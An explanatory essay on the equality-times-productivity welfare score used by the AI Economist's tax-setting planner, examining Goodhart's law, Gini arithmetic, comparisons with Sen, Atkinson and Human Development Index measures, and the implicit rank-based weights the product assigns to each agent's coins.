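# Goodhart's law and the choice of a welfare metric for a simulated society

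## A simulated economy and the number its planner maximises

A welfare metric is a single number intended to measure how well a society is doing, so that governments and others can rank policies. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less accurate once somebody makes it the target. The law becomes relevant when a planner, meaning whoever or whatever sets the taxes, tries to maximise a welfare metric. The planner can be a learning algorithm. It sets taxes for simulated people, they change how they work in response, and it adjusts the taxes again until the metric stops rising. A person has to choose the metric beforehand, and the resulting taxes depend on that choice.

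The best-known attempt is the AI Economist, a project by the research arm of the software company Salesforce. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) gave their planner one main score, the simulated society's equality multiplied by its productivity. Both terms have exact definitions in the paper that don't quite match their everyday meanings.

### Wood, stone, houses and taxes

The simulated world is a grid of cells, 25 by 25 for a population of four and 40 by 40 for a population of ten. In the journal version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) call it Gather-Trade-Build, after the three things its inhabitants do. Wood and stone appear at random on certain cells, and an agent (one simulated person) gathers them by walking there. The agent can sell a unit of either to another agent on an open market for between 0 and 10 coins, or use one unit of each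 to build a house, which immediately earns it coins.

Building houses is the only way new coins enter the simulation. Selling wood moves coins from buyer to seller without changing the total. Zheng and colleagues think of the payment for a house as coming from a wider economy outside the simulation, so the coins in circulation at any moment equal the total paid for houses so far.

Agents earn between 10 and 30 coins per house, depending on their building skill, which stays fixed during a run. In the four-agent world of 2020, the payoffs were 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins. Agents also start in different places, and some corners of the map have wood, some stone, some both and some neither. In one family of ten-agent maps, a strip of water divides the map in two, and only the upper half has wood. Skill and location produce most of the inequality. They also lead to a division of labour, in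 which the less skilled mostly learn to gather and sell materials while the most skilled buy them and build.

A run lasts 1,000 steps, or ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year the planner announces a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The bracket boundaries copy the American federal schedule of 2018 at one coin per thousand dollars, so they lie at 9.7, 39.475, 84.2, 160.725, 204.1 and 510.3 coins. Rates are marginal, so each applies only to income inside its bracket. Under the 2018 American rates (10 per cent in the first bracket, then 12, 22, 24 and so on), an agent that earned 100 coins would owe about 18.2. The planner may choose any multiple of 5 per cent from 0 to 100 for each bracket, which gives 21 options per bracket and about 1.8 billion possible schedules.

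At the end of the year the planner collects the tax and returns all of it in equal shares. Everyone faces the same tax schedule, so low earners usually get back more than they paid. Because all the tax is returned, it can change the total number of coins only by changing how much people build.

### Agents and planner learn together

The agents and the planner both learn from scratch by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that have led to more reward. Each agent's reward depends on its own coins and effort, while the planner's depends on the score. Zheng and colleagues call this two-level learning, in which the agents adapt to the taxes at the inner level and the planner adapts the taxes to the agents at the outer level.

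The agents and the planner learn in the same runs, so the best strategy for each keeps changing as the other learns. Zheng and colleagues argue that training the agents first and then searching for the taxes that suit them would be pointless, because agents trained under one tax schedule would behave differently under another. A score obtained from frozen agents would not measure how well a policy works once people have adjusted to it.

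That makes training unstable, so effort and taxes are introduced gradually. The agents first practise for 50 million steps in a world without taxes, while the penalty for effort is phased in. Many actions take effort and few bring in money, so an untrained agent facing the full penalty would learn to stand still. Taxes are then introduced, with a maximum rate that rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent. For a while the training procedure also keeps the planner's rates close to random, so that the agents experience a wide range of tax schedules before the planner starts to optimise them. The planner begins to optimise in earnest after roughly 30 million steps of this second phase, which runs to a billion. Its score is informative about a tax only if the agents have had time to respond sensibly to that tax. When Zheng and colleagues let the planner start too early, it failed to improve its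 score, partly because the agents were still behaving badly and their mistakes distorted the reward.

The planner receives data on market prices, what each agent owns and what each earned in the previous year, but not on skill. This follows a standard framework in optimal taxation theory, developed by the economist James Mirrlees. If a government could tax ability directly, the tax would not discourage anyone from working, because nobody could reduce their bill by working less. When it can tax only earnings, it has to account for people earning less in response.

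### The score, worked by hand

The equality half of the score rests on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. It compares every person with every other. Write C for an agent's coins and N for the number of agents. Then

Gini = (sum of |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| over all i and j) ÷ (2 × N × sum of all coins).

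Suppose four agents hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. The gaps within the six pairs of agents are 10, 20, 30, 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 100. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 200. The denominator is twice the number of agents times the total number of coins, or 2 × 4 × 100 = 800. The Gini index is therefore 200/800, or 0.25.

In a small population the index cannot reach 1. If one of the four held all 100 coins, the gaps would add up to 300, the numerator would be 600 and the index 0.75. In general the ceiling is (N − 1)/N. Zheng and colleagues rescale for this, so that their equality measure always runs from 0 (one agent owns everything) to 1 (all own the same):

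equality = 1 − (N/(N − 1)) × Gini

productivity = sum of all coins

score = equality × productivity

For the four agents above, equality is 1 − (4/3) × 0.25, or about 0.67. Productivity is 100, and the score is about 66.7.

If every agent in the 2020 world built the same number of houses from materials it gathered itself, the four payoffs would give a Gini index of about 0.14 and an equality of about 0.81. This is the inequality that comes from skill alone. Any further inequality has to come from some agents building more than others, or from trade.

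Suppose the planner now taxes all income at a flat 50 per cent. If nobody changes their behaviour, it collects 50 coins and returns 12.5 to each agent, leaving them with 17.5, 22.5, 27.5 and 32.5. The gaps and the Gini index both halve, so equality rises to 0.83 and the score to 83.3. But agents who keep only half of what they earn may well earn less. If all four cut their earnings by a fifth, the total drops to 80, equality stays at 0.83, and the score returns to 66.7. A planner maximising this score would therefore accept the tax only if earnings fell by less than a fifth.

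"Productivity" here means the sum of everyone's money, whereas economists normally use the word for output per hour or per worker. A population that works twice as long and earns twice as much has therefore doubled its productivity. The sum counts the coins each agent has accumulated since the run began, after taxes and transfers, rather than a single year's income. An agent that earned a fortune in the first tax year and nothing afterwards still counts as rich in the tenth, as long as it has not spent the money.

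### From a score to a reward

At each step, the planner's reward is the change in the score since the previous step. If the score goes from 0 to 40, falls to 35 and ends at 60, the rewards are +40, −5 and +25, which sum to 60. The intermediate values always cancel, so a planner that maximises the plain sum of its rewards maximises the score at the end of the run, regardless of how the society reached it.

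Zheng and colleagues discount later rewards in the sum by a factor of 0.998 per step, so a gain at step 500 counts for about 0.37 of a gain at the start, and a gain at the last step for about 0.14. The discounted sum can be rearranged as a weighted average of the score over the whole run, in which the final score has a weight of about 14 per cent, so training gives the planner some credit for making people prosperous and equal early. Zheng and colleagues say that they chose the factor for its practical benefits and did not otherwise tune it for performance, and nothing suggests that they meant it as a view about when prosperity should arrive. Still, the number that training pushes upwards is closely related to the end-of-run score that one would naturally quote, but differs from it.

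### What the agents themselves are after

The agents do not maximise the score, and it plays no part in their rewards. Each one maximises its own utility, a number that rises with its coins and falls with its accumulated labour L:

utility = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L.

The first term makes each extra coin worth a little less than the one before, and η (eta) sets how fast the value declines. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) give η as 0.23 in a preprint of *The AI Economist*. At that value, one more coin adds about 0.59 to the utility of an agent that has 10 coins and about 0.35 to that of an agent that has 100. The second term subtracts utility for effort. Every agent loses 0.21 for taking a step or gathering a unit of material, 0.05 for placing an order on the market, and 2.1 for building a house.

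Taxes reduce only the first term, the one for money. An agent in a 50 per cent bracket keeps half the coins from its next house, but building the house still takes 2.1 units of effort, in addition to the effort of walking and gathering. At a high enough tax rate, the house is no longer worth building. The conflict between equality and output follows from agents weighing money against effort, so it didn't have to be programmed into the simulation.

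The planner's score, unlike the agents' own formula, does not include labour, L. Two societies that both end up with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins therefore both score 66.7, even if the agents in one did twice the labour to get there. All four agents in that society are worse off by their own formula.

Labour does affect the planner's score indirectly. Agents stop working when it takes too much effort, which reduces the coins they collect and lowers the score, so the planner has to learn how effort affects agents' choices. But effort matters to the score only because it limits how many coins agents collect. If a schedule could induce people to work much harder for slightly more money, evenly spread, the score would rise. The designers could have counted labour directly, since they also trained planners on a second objective, a sum of the agents' own utilities weighted towards the poor, which subtracts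 the burden of labour.

### When a measure becomes a target

The worry about scores of this kind is older than machine learning. Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, but its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the growing habit of auditing British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more universities expect that grade of everyone, the less it distinguishes between students.

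Goodhart's law is about proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what we care about. Degree classes are a proxy for learning, and the number of coins and their distribution might be a proxy for how well life is going in Gather-Trade-Build. People invoke the law almost any time a proxy fails, which lumps together three kinds of failure with different causes.

Sometimes the metric is wrong from the start. If it counts only the simulated agents' coins, it leaves out how hard they work, so it would be a poor measure of how well they live even if no policy depended on it. Strictly speaking, this is not Goodhart's law, because the law concerns a measure that used to work.

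People can also game a measure, by learning what a rule is based on and changing their behaviour to alter the measurement. Gather-Trade-Build rules out the crudest version, because agents cannot hide income from the planner. Its high earners nevertheless learned to game the tax schedule by bunching their income into some years and earning little in others. This lowers their tax when rates fall as income rises. If, for example, the rate were 50 per cent on the first 100 coins and 10 per cent above that, an agent that earned 100 coins in each of two years would owe 100 in all, while one that earned nothing in the first year and 200 in the second would owe 60. When rates rise with income, bunching increases the tax bill, and Zheng and colleagues did not observe it under the American schedule. A year's income was a fair guide to an agent's long-run earnings until the tax bill depended on it.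 These agents game the schedule, though, and not the planner's score, which they have no reason to care about.

The planner's own search can also make the metric diverge from the goal, even if nobody tries to game it. Suppose that under most ordinary tax schedules people work about equally hard, so that a higher score does go with better lives. The planner can pick from 1.8 billion schedules, including unusual ones. If a few of these raise the score by getting people to work to exhaustion, the planner will tend to settle on them because the metric does not account for the exhaustion.

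A rough test separates the cases. If the metric would mislead even as a published statistic that nobody acts on, it was wrong from the start. If the problem goes away once the people under the rule stop adapting to it, they were gaming it. If the problem appears only when the planner searches hard, and grows as the planner searches harder, the search is causing it. A real case can have more than one of these causes. The missing labour term could be a flaw in the metric from the start or a problem caused by the search, depending on how much labour varies among the schedules a planner might actually choose.

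It might also not be a failure. Zheng and colleagues describe the product as a balance between equality and productivity, and they stress that their planner can be given any other objective instead. Someone who cares only about the total number of coins and how evenly people hold them has no reason to object to a score that ignores effort. The omission matters when the score is used to measure how well the agents are doing, because the utility function that the designers gave them includes effort.

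## Why equality and output are multiplied

The obvious way to score a society on both output and equality is to add its total coins to a weighted measure of its equality. Most arguments for multiplying the two instead are objections to having to choose that weight. The product comes from welfare economics, where it appeared more than forty years before the AI Economist.

The four agents from the worked example are enough to test the arguments. Without the tax, they have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, so equality is 0.67 and the total is 100. With the flat tax and earnings down by a fifth, equality is 0.83 and the total is 80. The product is 66.7 in both cases.

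### What goes wrong with a sum

With a weighted sum, the better outcome depends on the weight. The tax raises equality by 0.167 and lowers output by 20 coins, so the two outcomes tie when the weight is 120, and the planner imposes the tax only if the weight is higher than that. The weight is the number of coins worth giving up to go from complete inequality to complete equality. Few people have a firm view on whether that number is nearer 50 or 500, and a designer who multiplies equality by output doesn't have to choose one.

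The weight also has a unit. If the designer picks 150 coins, the taxed society wins by 205 to 200. If the designer then counts money in hundredths of a coin but leaves the weight at 150, the untaxed society wins by 10,100 to 8,125, although nobody's life has changed. The product becomes 100 times larger in both societies, so they still tie. *Designing the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index (IHDI)* (Alkire and Foster, 2010) uses the same argument for multiplying in an index of health, schooling and income. Rescaling one component changes every country's score by the same proportion, which preserves the rankings and the percentage gaps between countries.

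This is convenient, but a designer could get the same result from a sum by converting the weight along with the money or by measuring output as a share of a fixed baseline. The two methods differ more when a society grows. If everyone becomes ten times richer, a planner with a fixed weight of 120 will still give up at most 120 coins to go from complete inequality to complete equality. That is now a small share of output, so equality has almost no effect on the planner's choices. A planner that multiplies will give up ten times as many coins as before. Whether rich and poor societies should give up the same share of their output for equality is an ethical question, and a designer who multiplies assumes that they should, possibly without noticing.

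### The exchange rate inside the product

The product therefore implicitly sets how many coins a gain in equality is worth. In the untaxed society, a fall of 0.01 in the Gini index is worth about 2 coins, because the score stays the same if the index drops from 0.25 to 0.24 and the total drops from 100 coins to about 98. In a society with the same shares and 1,000 coins, the same fall is worth about 20 coins. With 100 coins and a Gini index of 0.5, it is worth about 4. In general, a small gain in equality is worth that gain times productivity divided by equality, so it is worth most in rich, unequal societies.

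Multiplying equality by output means that a 1 per cent gain in equality makes up for a loss of about 1 per cent of output (1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999). For larger changes the two percentages differ, so a 25 per cent gain in equality, from 0.67 to 0.83, offsets only a 20 per cent loss of output. A percentage of equality is an odd quantity, though, because the same distance on the scale is a much larger percentage when equality is low. Raising equality from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles it and would justify losing half of all output, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 would justify losing about 5 per cent.

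Nothing forces the rate to be one for one, either. A designer could raise equality to some power k before multiplying:

score = equality^k × productivity

If the score raises equality to the power k, one per cent more equality makes up for roughly k per cent less output. Under the flat tax, the largest fall in earnings that the planner tolerates is 20 per cent when k is 1, 36 per cent when k is 2, and about 11 per cent when k is 0.5. Leaving the exponent out is the same as setting k to 1. The logarithm of the score is k × log(equality) + log(productivity), a weighted sum in which k is the weight on the logarithm of equality.

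The zero point of the equality scale also matters. If Zheng and colleagues had used one minus the ordinary Gini index, without rescaling it for small populations, equality would be 0.75 without the tax and 0.875 with it, and the planner would accept the tax only if earnings fell by less than about 14 per cent. The effect of rescaling fades as the population grows, but with four agents it makes the planner willing to accept a noticeably larger fall in earnings for more equality.

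### A zero in either factor

Multiplication also keeps extreme societies from scoring well. If the metric instead added output to 300 times equality, four agents with one coin each (4 + 300 = 304) would rank above the untaxed society (100 + 200 = 300). Their products are 4 and 66.7. Because equality is at most 1, a society with almost no output always has a low product, and a society in which one agent owns everything scores zero regardless of its output.

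The drawback of multiplying is that when one factor is zero, the other has no effect on the score. If one agent owns everything, the score is 0 whether it owns 100 coins or a million. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, objects to the same property in the Human Development Index, a United Nations index that has multiplied its components since 2010. In his example, a country scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income. If its health score rises to 0.8, a simple average rises from 0.3 to 0.4, while the multiplied index stays at 0.

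Real data contain zeros, which statisticians have to replace with an arbitrary number before computing a multiplied index. For a related index of gender inequality, the United Nations Development Programme recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1 per cent. Anand asks why the programme didn't use 0.01 per cent or any other small number, given how sensitive a multiplied index is to the choice.

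Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, is more sympathetic. He argues that some failures may be so bad that success elsewhere no longer matters, but that the zero must then sit exactly at the level people consider catastrophic. Equality as Zheng and colleagues define it meets that condition reasonably well, since it reaches zero only when every agent but one has nothing. But it is much less sensitive to one person's destitution. If the four agents hold 0, 20, 30 and 50 coins, the score is still 46.7.

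### Sen's and Atkinson's welfare functions

Amartya Sen proposed measuring social welfare as mean income × (1 − Gini index), a form usually traced to his 1976 paper *Real National Income*. For the untaxed agents, this gives 25 × 0.75, or 18.75. The AI Economist's score differs only in using total income instead of the mean, which doesn't affect rankings when the population is fixed, and in stretching the equality scale.

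Sen's formula, the mean income times one minus the Gini index, gives the average lower income of two people drawn at random, when the same person can be drawn twice. If the two people must be different, the average is the AI Economist's score divided by the number of agents. In the six pairs of untaxed agents, the poorer one holds 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30 coins, which averages 16.7, a quarter of their score of 66.7. This interpretation may be the best reason to multiply these particular numbers, and it has little to do with units or zeros.

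In *On the measurement of inequality* (1970), Atkinson argued that conventional inequality measures such as the Gini index rest on implicit assumptions about social welfare, so he started from an explicit one. His central idea is the equally distributed equivalent income, the amount that would leave society as well off as it is now if everyone received it.

To compute it, we raise every income to the power 1 − ε, take the average, and undo the power. Here ε (epsilon) is the degree of inequality aversion. At 0 the result is the ordinary mean, 25 coins for the untaxed agents. At 2 it is the harmonic mean, 19.2 coins. At exactly 1 the method fails, because any income to the power 0 is 1, but as ε approaches 1 the result approaches the geometric mean. For four people that is the fourth root of the product of their incomes, here 22.1 coins.

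Atkinson then defined his inequality index as the share of mean income that the equivalent income falls short by. At an aversion of 1 it is 1 − 22.1/25, or about 0.115. Rearranging the definition gives

equally distributed equivalent income = mean income × (1 − Atkinson index).

The multiplication here follows arithmetically from defining inequality as a percentage loss. The ethical judgment is in the choice of ε, which the designer has to state. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, also interprets the Gini index as a percentage loss of welfare, and treats both formulas as means adjusted for inequality.

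The flat tax offers a way to compare how much the different formulas value equality. For each one, there is a largest fall in earnings at which the tax still breaks even:

| Objective | Largest acceptable fall in earnings |
|---|---|
| Total coins | 0% |
| Atkinson, aversion 1 (geometric mean) | 9% |
| Sen, mean × (1 − Gini) | 14% |
| Atkinson, aversion 2 (harmonic mean) | 19% |
| AI Economist, equality × productivity | 20% |
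| Equality squared × productivity | 36% |

In this example, the plain product puts slightly more weight on equality relative to output than Atkinson's formula does at an inequality aversion of 2. The order would change with other incomes. Atkinson's formula is particularly sensitive to the incomes of the very poor, and at an aversion of 1 or more, the whole measure is zero if even one person has no income.

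A full social welfare function takes everyone's income as an input. Economists call a formula that uses only average income and an inequality index an abbreviated welfare function. It is useful when a statistical office publishes only those two figures, but it loses information. Four agents with 5, 25, 35 and 35 coins have the same total and Gini index as the untaxed agents, so they also score 66.7, although the poorest has half as much. The geometric mean, by contrast, falls from 22.1 to 19.8. In a simulation the planner can see what every agent owns, so abbreviating saves it no effort. The main benefit is that human readers can see whether a higher score came from more output or more equality.

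### An explicit weight, or a simpler number

Stark (2025), in *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient*, objects that any rise in the top income raises Sen's measure, however unequal the society already is. For two people, Sen's formula simplifies to (3 × the lower income + the higher income) ÷ 4. An extra coin for the richer person counts for a third as much as one for the poorer, but it never counts against the score. (The AI Economist's stretched scale is harsher. With two agents its score is just twice what the poorer one holds.)

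Stark's alternative puts the weight in the open. He subtracts a measure of stress from total income, where stress is the sum of all the gaps between people's incomes divided by the size of the population. The idea goes back to Sen's remark that in any comparison the person with less may suffer from noticing it. With w as the weight on stress,

welfare = (1 − w) × total income − w × stress.

For two people, a rise in the higher income lowers welfare if w is above two thirds. Stark suggests finding w by asking people in a survey how much the lower income would have to rise to make up for a given rise in the higher one.

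Setting w to one half gives the same ranking as Sen's formula. The Gini index is stress divided by total income, so multiplying total income by one minus the Gini index leaves total income minus stress. Sen's product is therefore a weighted sum, with equal weights on income and on the gaps between incomes. Stark also gives a logarithmic version, which subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of stress. It therefore grows without limit as incomes become equal, even if everybody is equally poor.

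Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, would reject Stark's measure at high values of w because they require that giving one person more money, with everyone else's income unchanged, never lowers welfare. But they worry mainly that hardly anyone uses measures like Sen's and Atkinson's. They searched EconLit, a database of economic research, in March 2023 and found 61,493 documents mentioning average income, 744 mentioning the Atkinson index and 258 mentioning the Sen index.

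They suspect that the formulas put people off, so they tried to define simplicity precisely. Two of the properties they consider are that a country's figure is the population-weighted average of its regions' figures, and that the measure is in units of income. They prove that no measure with both properties always rises when income is transferred from a richer person to a poorer one. Sen's and Atkinson's measures are in units of income and rise with such transfers, so a country's figure can't in general be the average of its regions' figures.

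Kraay and colleagues instead use a measure without income units. Their "welfare gap" is the average factor by which people's incomes would have to grow to reach a reference level, which the World Bank sets at $25 a day. Someone living on $5 a day needs five times as much and someone on $50 needs half as much, so the average for the two is 2.75. Lower values are better. This measure is also the product of two factors, the reference level divided by mean income (0.91 here) and a measure of inequality (3.03). It equals the reference level divided by the harmonic mean of incomes, so it ranks societies exactly as Atkinson's formula does when inequality aversion, ε, is 2. It therefore includes a strong aversion to inequality, and most readers could compute it by hand without knowing about ε.

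### A year of life in Zimbabwe

The Human Development Index shows what a hidden exchange rate can do in practice. It combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head, each rescaled to run from 0 at a fixed minimum to 1 at a maximum. Income enters as a logarithm, so an extra dollar counts for less in richer countries. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced the simple average of the three components with their geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

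Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that compiles the index, defended the switch to a geometric mean in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. Under a simple average, the value of better health doesn't depend on how bad health already is. He argued that a country in the middle of an HIV epidemic should surely put more emphasis on health than it did before, and a geometric mean makes improvements in health count for more when health is worse.

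The Programme introduced an inequality-adjusted version in the same year, following Alkire and Foster. It uses Atkinson's formula with an inequality aversion of 1, multiplying the average of each component by one minus its Atkinson index before combining the three. Alkire and Foster interpret the result as a country's actual development, and the unadjusted index as its potential development if everyone had equal shares. Anand replies that life expectancy at birth is a property of a group, so it makes no sense to measure its inequality among individuals within the group.

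The best-known objection concerns the main index. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per head would keep a country's score constant if its life expectancy fell by a year. It was $0.51 a year in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would therefore raise the country's score. The highest valuation of a year of life was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest. The old index also put a low value on life in poor countries, but multiplying lowered the valuation further in all but eight of 169 countries.

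The floor of the income scale explains the Zimbabwean figure. The floor was $163 a year and Zimbabwe's income per head was $176, so its income component was about 0.01. An extra 52 cents raises that component by nearly 4 per cent. Because the components are multiplied, this offsets a loss of nearly 4 per cent in the health component, or about a year of life. The ceiling cancels out of this calculation, as Alkire and Foster's argument about units implies, but the floor does not. The same low income also means that better health adds very little to the score. Anand quotes Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo, through health alone. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that schooling had the opposite problem, because its implied value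 in the new index was many times its economic return.

Rodríguez answered that the index measures capabilities, the conditions that people have for building a meaningful life, and is not a utility function or a social welfare function. Income contributes to capabilities mainly by paying for basics such as food and shelter, so in rich countries another dollar adds almost nothing. On his reading, the 17,000-to-1 ratio compares what income and health contribute to capabilities in different places and does not measure how much a life is worth. He added that the new formula had lowered Africa's standing only slightly, from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world average.

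Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, objected that Rodríguez was inconsistent to treat the index's trade-offs as irrelevant while defending the new formula on the ground that the old one had the wrong trade-offs. This objection seems right. Ravallion did not object to making low achievements count for more, but he preferred a formula proposed by the economist Satya Chakravarty. The choice is less clear than either side suggested. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, concluded that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but the Human Development Index has more sensible rankings.

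Fleurbaey offers a better defence. Anyone would rather live an extra year with Italian income and schooling than with Zimbabwean, so it is reasonable for an extra year of life to add less to Zimbabwe's score than to Italy's. Saving lives in Zimbabwe can still be more urgent, because a separate function that combines the countries' scores into a judgement about the world can give priority to the worst-off. The Programme publishes the scores without any such function, and Fleurbaey thinks readers mistake the scores for that judgement.

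Rodríguez's and Fleurbaey's defences do not apply to the AI Economist's score. Its planner maximises the product directly, with no further function to restore priority to people the formula undervalues. The trade-offs built into the product therefore help determine the taxes people pay.

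## What the product rewards, person by person

The product appears to balance two properties of a whole society, and it is also a weighted sum of individual agents' coins. Each agent's weight depends only on how many agents are richer. In a society of four, the weight is 2 for the poorest agent and 0 for the richest, so giving the richest another coin doesn't change the score.

### From gaps to weights

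The weights follow in a few lines of algebra from formulas published by Zheng and colleagues, who do not report the weights themselves. The N agents are ranked from poorest (k = 1) to richest (k = N), and Cₖ is the number of coins agent k has.

The Gini index adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents. In each gap, the richer agent's coins have a plus sign and the poorer agent's have a minus sign. Agent k is the richer one in k − 1 pairs and the poorer one in N − k pairs. The difference between those two counts is 2k − N − 1, so

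sum of gaps = sum of (2k − N − 1) × Cₖ.

For four agents, the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3. If they hold 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the sum is −30 − 20 + 30 + 120 = 100, which equals the total of the six pairwise gaps.

The Gini formula counts every pair twice and divides by 2 × N × total coins, so the index is the sum of gaps divided by N × total coins. The correction for small populations multiplies this by N/(N − 1), and N cancels:

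equality = 1 − (sum of gaps) ÷ ((N − 1) × total coins).

Multiplying by the total removes it from the fraction:

score = total coins − (sum of gaps) ÷ (N − 1).

Each of agent k's coins therefore adds 1 through the total and subtracts (2k − N − 1)/(N − 1) through the gaps. Put together,

score = sum of 2(N − k)/(N − 1) × Cₖ.

For four agents the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, and the untaxed society scores 20 + 26.7 + 20 + 0 = 66.7, as before. In the ten-agent world the weights fall from 2 to 0 in steps of 2/9. The weights always average 1, so giving everyone a coin raises the score by the number of coins given.

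Agent k's weight is proportional to N − k, the number of agents richer than it. The richest agent therefore has zero weight, which also fits the earlier interpretation of the score as based on the lower holding in each pair, because the richest agent is never the poorer one.

### Three societies with the same score

Three very different societies of four agents all score 80:

| Coins held | Total coins | Equality | Score | Score with the ordinary Gini | Geometric mean |
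|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 20, 20, 20, 1,000 | 1,060 | 0.075 | 80 | 325 | 53.2 |
| 0, 40, 40, 40 | 120 | 0.67 | 80 | 90 | 0 |

Between the first society and the second, the total rises by a factor of 13.25 and equality falls by the same factor. The two changes cancel no matter how much the richest agent gains, because productivity and equality are computed from the same coins. Between the first society and the third, three agents double their money while the fourth loses everything.

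With the ordinary Gini index, which omits the correction for small populations, the three societies get different scores. The kth poorest agent's coins have a weight of (2N − 2k + 1)/N, which for four agents gives 7/4, 5/4, 3/4 and 1/4. The richest agent's extra 980 coins in the second society therefore add 245 to the score. The correction reduces that agent's weight to zero.

In larger populations, even the ordinary index gives the richest person almost no weight. The richest of ten agents has a weight of 0.1, and the richest of a million people has one millionth. *Bunching and Rank-Dependent Optimal Income Taxation* (Simula and Trannoy, 2020) gives the Gini weights for a large population as 2(1 − p), where p is the share of people who are poorer, so someone at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.02. A national planner using the Gini index would also give very little weight to top incomes.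 But the AI Economist's experiments had four or ten agents, so the person whose coins have no weight is a quarter or a tenth of the society.

### Transfers count by rank

The usual minimum test for a welfare measure is the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. It requires that moving money from a richer person to a poorer one, without making the giver the poorer of the two, count as an improvement, or at least not as a loss. The product passes because the weights fall at every step from poorest to richest, so such a transfer always moves money to someone with a higher weight.

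The principle doesn't specify how large the improvement should be. Under the product, it depends on how many places separate the giver from the receiver in the wealth ranking, not on how many coins. Suppose four agents hold 29, 30, 31 and 32 coins. Moving one coin from the third agent to the poorest raises the score by 2 − 2/3, or 1.33. The increase is the same if the four hold 1, 30, 1,000 and 5,000 coins, even though the gap between giver and receiver is then 999 coins instead of 2.

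In larger populations this can favour the wrong transfers. Suppose ten agents hold 5, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 and 60 coins. Moving a coin from the agent with 27 to the agent with 20 adds 1.56 to the score, because they are seven places apart in the ranking. Moving a coin from the agent with 20 to the agent with 5 adds only 0.22, because they are one place apart, even though the gap between their holdings is more than twice as wide. A planner can therefore raise the score more by moving coins across the crowded middle of the distribution than by moving them to the agent who needs them most.

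Creedy and Subramanian (2022), in *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements*, make the same point about every Gini-type measure with a thought experiment. Someone carries money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and we ask how much can leak before the transfer stops being worth making. Under a Gini-type measure, the answer depends only on the two people's ranks, but under Atkinson's formula, it depends on their incomes.

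With four agents, moving money from the second-richest to the poorest doesn't lower the product unless more than two thirds of it is lost on the way, whether the two hold 31 and 29 coins or 1,000 and 1. For the geometric mean, which is Atkinson's formula at an inequality aversion of 1, the limit for a small transfer is about 6 per cent in the first case and 99.9 per cent in the second. Most people's views are probably closer to the geometric mean, at least in accepting a larger loss when the gap is wider. When the money comes from the richest agent, the product stays the same even if all of it is lost.

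A designer can combine the two approaches. Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, propose measures in which an extra coin counts for less as the holder's income rises and as the holder's rank rises. The gap then matters again, but the designer must choose two parameters, and much of the appeal of multiplying was that it avoided such choices.

### One person with nothing

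No coin has a weight above 2. If the poorest agent loses everything, the score falls by twice the number of coins lost, however desperate the agent becomes. Other agents' gains can make up for this, and in a large population each of those gains can be small.

The third society in the table shows how much three agents must gain to offset a fourth agent's loss. If everyone starts with 20 coins and one agent drops to 0, the other three have to reach 40 each to bring the score back to 80. With ten agents, the other nine need only 25 each. With a thousand, the others need only about 20.04 each.

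This is partly a feature of any score that adds up people's holdings, since one person's loss is a smaller share of a larger total. The geometric mean, by contrast, is zero if anyone has nothing, whatever the others hold, and it falls steeply as anyone's holdings approach zero. If three of four agents hold 40 coins each, the fourth must hold at least 2.5 for the society to score as well as one in which all four hold 20.

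That makes the geometric mean hard to use early in a run of Gather-Trade-Build, because everyone starts with no coins. But a planner maximising it could not accept one agent's destitution in exchange for modest gains for the rest.

### Sen's axiom and its generalisations

Welfare economists deliberately weighted incomes by rank long before such weights appeared in the AI Economist's score. Simula and Trannoy credit Sen with introducing the Gini welfare function in 1974. His rank-order axiom makes the weight on each person's income equal to their rank from the top, so in a society of four, the richest person has a weight of 1 and the poorest a weight of 4. Creedy and Subramanian liken this to a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1781, under which candidates earn points according to their place on each ballot.

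In a society of four, Sen's rule weights each person by the number of people at least as rich, including that person, so the weights from poorest to richest are in the ratio 4:3:2:1. The AI Economist's score leaves the person out of the count, which gives 3:2:1:0. The ordinary Gini index is halfway between them, at 7:5:3:1. Including the person makes no noticeable difference in a country of millions, but with four agents it determines whether the richest counts at all.

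The axiom is attractive because a planner only needs to know who is poorer than whom, not how much more a coin is worth to a poor person than to a rich one, which is difficult to measure. But it assumes that all steps in the order are equal, so moving a coin from the second-poorest agent to the poorest counts for exactly as much as moving one from the richest to the second-richest.

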